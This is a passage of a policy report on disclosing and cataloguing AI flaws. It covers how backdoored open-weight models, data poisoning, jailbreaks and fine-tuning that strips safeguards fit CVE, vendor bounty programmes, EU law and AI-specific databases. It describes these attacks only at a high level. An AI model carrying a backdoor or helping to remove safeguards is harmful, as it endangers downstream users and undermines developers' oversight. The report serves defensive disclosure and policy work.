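The library's maintainers would receive the report about the loader. If they publish the library on GitHub, GitHub can assign the identifier, as it did for the PyTorch flaw. The main risk is delay. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers that year by early August. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli believed this was an annual record for any CNA. She said large numbers of inaccurate AI-written reports had arrived in the first four months. Later reports were mostly valid, which made the false ones harder to spot.

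Under a CVE Program pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic can assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. If the software's supplier isn't a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), they must offer it the option of using another CNA, and can publish a record themselves after 72 hours if nobody else has. The pilot's terms don't mention flaws in AI models.

Once the record is public, scanners can match it to installed copies of the library. Products that contain the library are harder to identify. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products built on it. Fine-tuned models add no further difficulty, because people running a fine-tuned copy need the same library update as people running the original, and neither group needs new weights.

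### A backdoor in an open-weight model

A researcher who finds a backdoor in a model's weights could report it to the developer, the site that hosts the weights, or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which brings together the companies affected by a flaw. It is less clear what any of them would do with the report.

If the developer were OpenAI, which has released open-weight models, whether the flaw received a CVE identifier would depend on how staff interpreted the company's policy. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy of 20 November 2025 covers technical flaws reported by outsiders that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to separate safety channels. The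 policy doesn't mention backdoors or weights. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is a kind of model behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would exclude it. But the backdoor also seriously compromises the integrity of something OpenAI distributes, so it could qualify for an identifier if weights count as software.

CERT/CC might help if the developer does not. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, director of threat analysis at its Software Engineering Institute, says her colleagues can issue CVE identifiers and publish notes to alert vendors and users.

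Such a notice would reach people who had downloaded the original model and follow vulnerability records. Users of derived models would probably hear nothing unless whoever fine-tuned their copy had read the notice, tested the copy and passed on the result. Nobody has the job of making sure this happens. *Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at Red Hat, noted "the apparent absence of AI model lifecycle and ownership processes" for public models.

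Even a developer that welcomes reports may be able to do little about a flaw at first. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a public trial of flaw reporting for the open model OLMo. Some reports involved legal advice, and the team changed the model's documentation during the trial to rule out that use. Improvements to the model had to wait for later versions. Changing the documentation was a sensible response to poor legal advice, but it would do little about a backdoor in a coding model. Only people who read the original model's page would see the warning, and they would still need the model to write code.

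### A fine-tuning service that removes safeguards

Only the host can repair its fine-tuning service, so the researcher has to report the flaw to the host. Finding a department that will accept the report is difficult. A security team may see the flaw as a safety problem, and a safety team may see it as a jailbreak, which many programmes exclude.

In March 2026, OpenAI tried to narrow this gap by opening a bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, among other subjects (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports to each other. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for those that involve particular harms, such as biological risks.

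The researcher's best hope would be OpenAI's clause for considering other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Better checks on fine-tuned models would be such a step. However, the people most at risk from a model without safeguards may not be OpenAI's users.

The flaw would probably not get an identifier, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign them to server-side issues, even though the CNA rules allow records for hosted services. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes one such record, CVE-2025-7021, for a flaw in OpenAI's hosted Operator agent that let an attacker capture passwords with a fake full-screen window.

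Government agencies also favour wider use of identifiers. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, written with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, counts online service providers as suppliers. According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, the guide advises suppliers to issue identifiers for flaws they find themselves as well as those outsiders report. OpenAI's policy covers only reports from outsiders.

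Even after the host repaired the service, customers whose models had lost their safeguards by accident would need to test or retrain those models. The host knows which accounts have created fine-tuned models, so if it chose to warn these customers, they could hear of the flaw sooner than users of a derived open-weight model would. Rival companies with the same flaw in their own services might never hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

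### Where other companies draw the line

Anthropic separates security from model behaviour much as OpenAI does. Its bounty rules of May 2026 cover infrastructure and code, while reports of jailbreaks and harmful content go to a separate email address. The rules also exclude insider compromises and the hijacking of outside components, either of which could be used to tamper with a model before its release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

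Google, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face all encourage some reports about AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh, placed them and Anthropic among nine "active supporters", based on policies collected up to about August 2025. Google said it was interested in model theft because a model's architecture and weights can be valuable intellectual property. Microsoft had a separate severity table for AI flaws, and Meta listed factors that reduce a payout, such as "limited internal access". Hugging Face called its list of categories "not exhaustive", so a backdoored weight file could still be in scope.

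A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks and model content from their disclosure programmes. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a company can accept reports of stolen weights and still refuse reports about its model's outputs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, a feedback button and a form for illegal content. Both are for reporting particular responses and have no place to describe a method. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A report about a fine-tuning service would also need to reach a person who could follow an explanation of how the safeguards failed, which none of these channels provided.

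### What 264 vendors accept

The Edinburgh study shows how typical these companies are. Piao, Li and Woods sampled vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches, and found 168 documents. They then sorted every passage about AI, which came from 48 vendors. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely.

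Only 46 vendors (17%) had explained how to report AI flaws. Another 115 (44%) had a reporting channel but no guidance on AI. The remaining 103 (39%) had no channel or, in seven cases, explicitly refused AI reports. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
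| Extracting a model | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's named types do not include weight editing or the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning. A backdoored file could fall under poisoning or the supply chain, and vendors that mention these types usually accept them.

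Whether a vendor accepts the fine-tuning report might depend on its wording. When a policy defines a flaw by the security goal it violates, such as authorisation, vendors nearly always accept it, but they often reject jailbreaks. The researcher could truthfully describe the flaw as a jailbreak or as a customer getting around the host's controls, and the second description would probably have a better chance of acceptance.

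The study covers written policies, and vendors may accept reports of flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that run bounties for other companies, had added OWASP's LLM list to their categories, so a researcher could select poisoning even if the vendor's own rules didn't mention it, though the vendor could still reject the report.

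### Why vendors keep safety separate

Eight vendors said they excluded AI reports because there was too little demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because people couldn't reproduce the problem reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

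These are reasonable arguments about jailbreaks. A security team can fix a faulty database query in a day, but it can't retrain a model every time someone finds a new jailbreak. It also makes sense for the people who train models to handle reports about training.

The arguments fit the other flaws less well. A backdoor can harm someone who has done nothing unusual, and a researcher who knows the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor. OpenAI's point about fixes applies to a backdoor but hardly to the fine-tuning service, because the host can change the service's checks.

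Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect another motive. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later be used to prove negligence. That fear would give a company a reason to leave reports unanswered, but their evidence is indirect, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was avoiding liability or its safety team was overworked.

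### One report for many recipients

In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee called for a disclosure process covering AI flaws beyond security vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a workshop on outside testing of AI that same year called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, grew out of that workshop.

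To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms differed widely. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while MITRE ATLAS's had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most of the 12 asked for little more than the model's name, although developers also need to know its version and how the person reporting the flaw accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product.

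Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system diverts cases involving such material because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers determine the later questions, and only six fields are compulsory. They don't have to decide whether the flaw is a security or safety issue. They can then send one machine-readable report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, or download it and send it themselves.

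This addresses a problem that CERT/CC has seen. McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, and says people who do report one often tell a single vendor and don't check whether others have the same flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company, which leaves them to find and contact all of those companies themselves. FLARE-AI can pass a report to CERT/CC's coordination system, where specialists decide whether to bring in other vendors.

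The researcher with the backdoor could therefore notify the developer, Hugging Face and CERT/CC in one step, and the researcher with the fine-tuning flaw could notify several hosts. The recipients would still decide how to respond. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its flaw categories draw on OWASP's lists, so it may repeat their confusions. Longpre and colleagues also leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work, so for now users of derived models would be no better informed.

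Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. Researchers could publish after companies had time to fix the flaw. At present, OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require confidentiality agreements that can last indefinitely. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets researchers tell other vendors.

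A waiting period would suit the fine-tuning service, because the host can repair it before anyone publishes the flaw. It would be less useful for an open-weight model. The developer could prepare clean weights in that time, but people would keep using copies with the backdoor and couldn't protect themselves until somebody told them about it.

### What European law requires

Some European rules require companies to report flaws even if the companies' own policies exclude them. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. A manufacturer must warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. It must also inform affected users.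 Most of the Act's other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

The Act defines software as computer code, so it's unclear whether the definition covers a weight file supplied on its own. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so stripping the safeguards from one's own copy of a model doesn't qualify.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", meaning tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". A doctored model that a company then fine-tunes fits that wording better than one it installs unchanged. But this is a duty to protect the system, and discovering a poisoned model doesn't by itself oblige anyone to report it.

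The Act requires a report when a serious incident occurs, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, is five days.

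The table applies these duties to the three flaws. Its entries are interpretations, because the rules are new and were written mostly with other cases in mind.

| Duty | Loader bug | Backdoored open-weight model | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, once attackers use it against a commercial product that contains the library | Only if attackers have used it and the weights count as part of a software product | Probably not, if the service stands alone |
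| AI Act, Article 73 | Only after a serious incident in a high-risk system | Only after a serious incident in a high-risk system | Only if a resulting model causes a serious incident in a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Only if it leads to a serious incident with a covered model | Only for a covered model, after a serious incident | Only for a covered model, after a serious incident |

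A researcher's demonstration would not trigger any of these duties, because they apply only after exploitation or harm. This threshold is reasonable for the loader bug, which the ordinary CVE process would usually catch earlier. For the backdoor and the fine-tuning service, there may be no earlier public warning. Companies would also have trouble recognising when they had reached the threshold. If a coding model inserts a security hole and an intruder uses it months later, investigators may find the hole and never suspect the model.

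## Whether to extend the old catalogues or build new ones

People who think the catalogues handle attacks on models badly disagree about the remedy. Some want CVE and CWE to cover models properly, and others want a separate system. NVIDIA would keep models out of CVE almost entirely.

### NVIDIA's case against records for models

In its 2025 post, NVIDIA sorts proposed CVE records for models into three groups: bugs in the surrounding software, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviours common to all models, such as memorising training data. It thinks only the software bugs belong in CVE.

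It argues, roughly, that a model under attack is usually doing what its training made it do, and that most attacks work on any model, so a record for one model contains nothing specific to that model. It also argues that a record is useful only if it identifies something people can fix, and concludes that CVE records should be about the frameworks that load models and the applications that expose them.

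NVIDIA compares a model to the database in a blind SQL injection attack, in which an attacker sends queries through a badly written application and works out the database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let the queries through. NVIDIA views jailbreaks and attempts to copy a model through its answers the same way.

This comparison works well for attacks on an unpoisoned model, but a poisoned model is more like a database whose maker shipped a version that returns false data whenever a query contains a certain phrase. Application programmers could check every query and still get false data. Few people would object to a CVE record for that database.

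NVIDIA partly agrees. It calls poisoned weights a "discrete, trackable artifact" and allows that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a record, but it doesn't extend this exception to tampered weights. The premise about normal behaviour is a weaker reason to exclude tampered weights than poisoned ones, because a poisoned model still does what its training made it do and a tampered model no longer does.

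The premise does hold when an owner removes the safeguards from their own copy of a model, much as someone might turn off the password on their own database. Both versions of the model do what they were trained to do, the original by its developer and the altered one by its owner.

NVIDIA's claim that most attacks apply to all models is true of attack methods but not of their results. Any application that builds queries from outside text is open to SQL injection, but LiteLLM's CVE record covers only the versions that contained the mistake. Similarly, nearly every large model is open to poisoning, but only some contain a backdoor with a particular trigger. The claim therefore supports a CWE entry on poisoning, but it is a poor reason to refuse a CVE record for a backdoored model.

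It is much stronger for the removal of safeguards, since records for different open-weight models would be nearly identical.

Under the CVE rules, CNAs are to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. Users who can't repair a backdoored model can still stop using it or restrict what it may do, but they need to know which model is affected. NVIDIA's objection is more convincing when nobody can connect a poisoned web page to a model, or when a private owner doesn't want a model's safeguards restored.

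NVIDIA's conclusion about where records belong works well for a bug in a model loader. It also suits a hosted fine-tuning service whose checks a customer can evade, because the host can repair the service. It works badly for a backdoored coding model that 200 products use. Each product would need its own record, even though none of their suppliers could retrain the model, and people who ran the model directly might get no warning.

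NVIDIA has an interest in keeping models out of CVE. It publishes open-weight models and is the CNA for its own products, so excluding models would spare it from publishing some awkward records. Its argument is still sound for most of the attacks it discusses.

### A T-shirt and a training method

Spring, Galyardt, Householder and VanHoudnos had already examined what would happen under the opposite policy, if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, presented in October 2020. All four worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

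The first case was gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights during training. CERT/CC had published a notice that attackers could fool classifiers trained this way, but had not assigned the flaw a CVE identifier. Under the rules of the time, a flaw in a shared specification needed a single identifier if nobody could use the specification securely. There was no known secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules seemed to require one identifier for every product that relied on it.

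Several analysts at CERT/CC thought the flaw belonged in CWE rather than CVE. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier could take responsibility for it, and attackers can't reach every model trained with it. Many organisations also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, but the only known remedy was to put other defences around the model. Spring and colleagues didn't settle which catalogue the flaw belonged in.

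A trained model was an easier case because it has a version and can stay in use for years. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors. A record for those detectors could include fairly specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. They also found a possible precedent for such a record in CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

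But the policy would have drawbacks. At the time, attackers could fool any model if they knew how it was defended, so every release would have started with open CVE records. Analysts using CVSS are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case, and the flaw in gradient descent scored 10.0, the maximum. Researchers who thought a CVE record would hurt their reputation might also stop sharing their models.

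Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred model records a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE records of all kinds in 2019. That many would add little to the more than 100,000 CVEs of 2026. But their estimate may be too low now that public sites host thousands of altered language models.

Neither of their examples involved tampering. The T-shirt exploits a weakness that untampered models share, but a planted backdoor is specific to one model and those derived from it, so the case for recording it is stronger than for anything they tested. Removing safeguards is more like the gradient descent example, and a single CWE entry would probably describe it better than hundreds of CVE records.

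Spring and colleagues also considered a list of 11 deliberate attacks on machine learning, including poisoning, backdoors and model theft, compiled mainly by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. CWE had an entry for one of these attacks, so they concluded that it needed at least ten more. CWE has since added three AI-specific entries, none of which covers poisoning, backdoors or theft.

### AI as a type of software

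Spring later moved to CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program. In August 2023, Lai and Spring wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system" and that its developers should start with established security practices. They wanted AI engineers to adopt CVE identifiers and to list models and training data in software bills of materials.

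This is nearly the reverse of NVIDIA's policy, although both sides reject a separate regime for AI. NVIDIA argues that models should have no records because vulnerabilities belong in software, whereas Lai and Spring argue that models should have them because AI is software. The word "software" evidently doesn't settle whether a weight file can have a vulnerability.

The position also affects paperwork. Software suppliers to the US government attest on a standard form that they follow secure development practices. Spring (2024) recommended adding any new practices for generative AI to that form, so suppliers would not need a second one.

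Ordinary security practice prevents some attacks on weights. Lai and Spring point out that an attacker can change a model's outputs by breaking into the system it runs on, and good access control makes that harder. A bill of materials that lists training data would also help a developer trace poisoned data. Lai and Spring acknowledge that some problems are specific to AI, but think these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

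That is sensible advice for a company with exposed servers, but it offers less protection against someone who plants comments on a public website without touching the developer's systems, or against a backdoored model that a company installs on a well-protected machine. An owner who removes safeguards may also do so on a fully secure system.

CISA has continued to favour a single system. At VulnCon, an annual vulnerability management conference, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). Chris Gibson, the head of FIRST, wants AI companies to become CNAs (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*, 2026).

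Both were responding mainly to the large number of ordinary bugs that AI tools find. But CNAs also get the first say on flaws in their own products, so bringing AI companies into the programme could increase or reduce the number of model flaws recorded, depending on how those companies define a flaw.

### A sharing centre and new kinds of disclosure

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for new ways to share information about attacks on AI. The company supports an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the White House recommended in July 2025. Organisations in industries such as health care already use ISACs to warn one another about threats.

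Palo Alto Networks says CVE has traditionally excluded harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. That is an overstatement, because the xz backdoor received an identifier and the rules let CNAs treat maliciously modified products as vulnerabilities, but it may still fairly describe what happens to models in practice. The company wants the CVE Program to adopt new standards for AI, rather than a rival to CVE, because defenders already use CVE.

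An AI-ISAC could help with data poisoning in a way the catalogues can't. A developer that found planted text could send the web addresses to other developers, who could remove the pages from their training data. Members could also circulate the hash of a backdoored weight file within hours, but many people who download open-weight models would not be members. An AI-ISAC couldn't stop an owner from removing a model's safeguards, but it could warn banks, for example, that a capable model without safeguards was in circulation.

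Palo Alto Networks sells security products, including some for AI, and better threat information would make those products more useful. Its proposal would still benefit defenders who aren't its customers, if the warnings reached them.

*Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities* (Kian and Ferguson, 2025), a VulnCon 2025 talk by two speakers from RAND, compared AI flaws with the existing catalogues and discussed two newer disclosure schemes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed the first, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), for AI flaws beyond security vulnerabilities. The second, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC), is for warning governments and defenders about a model's dangerous capabilities.

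Flaw disclosure would suit a fine-tuning service that weakens safeguards by accident, because the person reporting the flaw wouldn't have to show that anyone had attacked the service. Capability disclosure is more relevant to the private owner, since the danger depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. Neither kind of disclosure would give users a lasting list of affected models. RAND, a non-profit institute, has a less obvious commercial interest in the choice than NVIDIA or Palo Alto Networks.

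### Specialised schemes for AI

Several organisations have already built or proposed catalogues for AI. They differ mainly in whether they list attack methods, flaws in particular models, or past harm.

MITRE modelled ATLAS, its list of attack methods, on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how ATLAS covers the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to impact. The list includes data poisoning, and it treats a backdoor inside a model as a way for an attacker to keep access. ATLAS helps a security team plan its defences, but the team can't use it to find out whether a model it has downloaded contains a backdoor.

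NIST's 2025 taxonomy also lists methods, including several ways to poison data or models. One of the attacker objectives it lists for generative AI is misuse, in which someone gets around restrictions the system's owner has imposed. This category fits fairly well when a customer evades a host's checks, but not when someone owns a copy of the model and imposes no restrictions on it.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is the closest of these schemes to CVE. It gives each entry an identifier and sorts flaws under security, ethics and performance. In one 2025 report, a named model that classifies text as positive or negative rates the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The report shows that a public record can describe a particular model's learned behaviour even when there is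 no attacker and no faulty line of code.

AVID's size is unclear. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site, while Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, report more than 1,500 entries as of July 2026. They may have counted different things at different times. Krawczyk and colleagues think AVID is promising but needs more contributors.

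The AI Incident Database records alleged harm and near-harm, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Its entries name the system, the organisation believed to have deployed it and the people harmed. It had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but contributors are inconsistent in filling in the optional fields, such as the attacker's intent and the type of failure.

Bieringer and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for recording security incidents, based partly on calls with 12 specialists. It is already the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Vulnerabilities and incidents have separate records that can be linked, because one flaw may cause many incidents. The vulnerability record separately specifies whether the problem came from data, weights or code, which the older catalogues often fail to distinguish.

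Their team includes employees of Microsoft, IBM, Qualcomm and Palo Alto Networks, which would have to file such reports or could sell tools that use them. It also includes people from universities, non-profits and Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

The table shows where the three attacks would go in each scheme, with separate rows for safeguard removal by a host's customer and by a private owner. Some placements are interpretations.

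| Attack | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy, 2025 | AVID | AI Incident Database | Bieringer and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Several kinds of poisoning | Data poisoning | Only after harm or near-harm | Vulnerability that came from data |
| Weight editing | Backdoor in a model | Model poisoning | Model compromise, under supply chain | Only after harm or near-harm | Vulnerability that came from weights |
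| Safeguards removed by a host's customer | No clear match in 2025 | Misuse, but no entry for the method | No clear place | Only after harm or near-harm | Probably a vulnerability in the service |
| Safeguards removed by a private owner | No clear match in 2025 | No clear place | No clear place | Only after harm or near-harm | Doubtful, since the owner's system is intact |

All of the specialised schemes handle poisoning and weight editing better than CWE does, but most still have trouble with private owners who alter their own models. The AI Incident Database can record a fraud committed with such a model because an entry doesn't depend on whether the owner was allowed to alter it. But it can do so only after the victim has lost the money and someone has discovered that the criminal used the model.

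### What the newer schemes lack

ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy assign IDs to types of attack, so neither can identify a particular backdoored model. They also have no severity scores. NIST publishes its taxonomy as a document and revises it occasionally, which is fine for definitions but too slow for urgent warnings.

Bieringer and colleagues want every incident to have a unique label, issued by a governing body similar to the CNAs. They leave severity scores for later. When three of them coded the same five incidents, their agreement averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. They disagreed most about harm, and also about whether an incident could affect other systems. Agreement with ChatGPT was only about 0.55, so automation may not save much work, although newer models might do better.

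Some early reviewers found the scheme bureaucratic because it requires information that people may not have or may not want to share. It also doesn't cover AI agents yet, which is a serious gap because backdoors do the most damage in models that can run commands.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes replacing most of the old cataloguing system. Its AI Vulnerability Database would have its own identifiers, list of weaknesses and severity scores, which analysts would update as a model changed. Each record would have 15 elements, including the root cause, the affected products and the remedy.

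The four classes of weakness are poor validation, poor handling of data, learning algorithms that are too easy to mislead, and poor privacy protection. Poisoning fits several. An edited weight file fits none well, because the attacker may change it after the developer has validated the data and finished training. An owner's removal of safeguards has no obvious place either.

Their sample record shows how hard the form would be to fill in. It describes a method for working out whether a particular person's data was in a training set. It covers services from both Google and Amazon, and lists Facebook as the model's creator and a severity of 9.0. NVIDIA could reasonably cite it as a record that describes a general method of attack instead of a flaw in one product.

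Derived models would also remain a problem for a new database, because their hashes differ from the original's. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest finding modified copies by adapting "fuzzy" hashes, which give similar files similar fingerprints. This might help trace a model's descendants. But Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, and a fingerprint that ignores small changes would probably also match the backdoored file to the clean original.

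### The cost of splitting the record

A single list helps defenders because they don't have to know in advance what kind of flaw they are looking for. Suppose a company downloads a model file that contains both malicious code and a backdoor in its weights. If CVE covers only the code and an AI database covers the backdoor, the company's scanner may report only the malicious code. The security team could then update PyTorch, convert the weights to a safe format and keep using the backdoored model.

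Links between databases would reduce this risk, but only four of the nine collections of AI incidents and flaws that Bieringer and colleagues compared link to CVE. Seven of the nine let users export data in machine-readable form, so connecting more of them should be technically feasible. Somebody would have to keep the links accurate as suppliers renamed models and users published new copies.

Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member writing as todb in *Dispatch from VulnCon* (2026), warned against returning to "unconnected, disparate databases" for different regions or industries. CISA also argues against fragmentation, saying that national cyber defence depends on a reliable, government-led system. Both have a stake in the CVE Program, but people who have to search several databases during an emergency would probably agree with them.

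Keeping everything in CVE would also cause problems, because the programme is already short of time for ordinary bugs. At a conference in August 2026, Microsoft's Elizabeth Eigner said that vulnerabilities were arriving "at an AI pace" while people still processed them "at a human scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Flaws in models would need analysts who understand training and can test a suspected backdoor.

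Specialists could do this work without a separate public list. Spring and colleagues suggested a response team for open-source machine learning, like those that exist for industrial control systems. If the CVE Program made such a team a CNA, it could investigate backdoored models from anonymous uploaders and publish the results in the CVE records that scanners already check. It would also be more independent than a developer deciding whether its own model has a flaw. But it would need funding, and it could do little when an owner deliberately removes a model's safeguards.
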